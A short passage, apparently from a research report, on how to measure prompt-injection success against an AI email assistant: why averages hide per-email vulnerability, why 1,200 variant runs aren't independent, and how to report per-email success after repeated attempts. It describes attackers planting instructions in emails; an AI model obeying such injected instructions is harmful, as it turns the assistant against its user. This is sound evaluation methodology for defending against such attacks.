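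A single average can hide such differences. Suppose one assistant has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, regardless of the email, while another always fails on 5% of emails and never on the rest. Both have a 5% attack success rate on the first attempt. After 100 attempts on each email, the attacker will have succeeded at least once on more than 99% of emails with the first assistant, but on only 5% with the second.

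The same problem affects how researchers count trials in the email test. Two orders, two roles and three types of injected instruction make 12 attacked versions of each email, so 100 emails give 1,200 runs. These runs aren't independent, because an email that makes the assistant fail in one version may well do so in others. It is safer to count each email once and report the share of emails on which the attacker has succeeded at least once after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If the attacker never succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is then 3%, based on 100 emails, instead of 0.25%, based on 1,200 runs.
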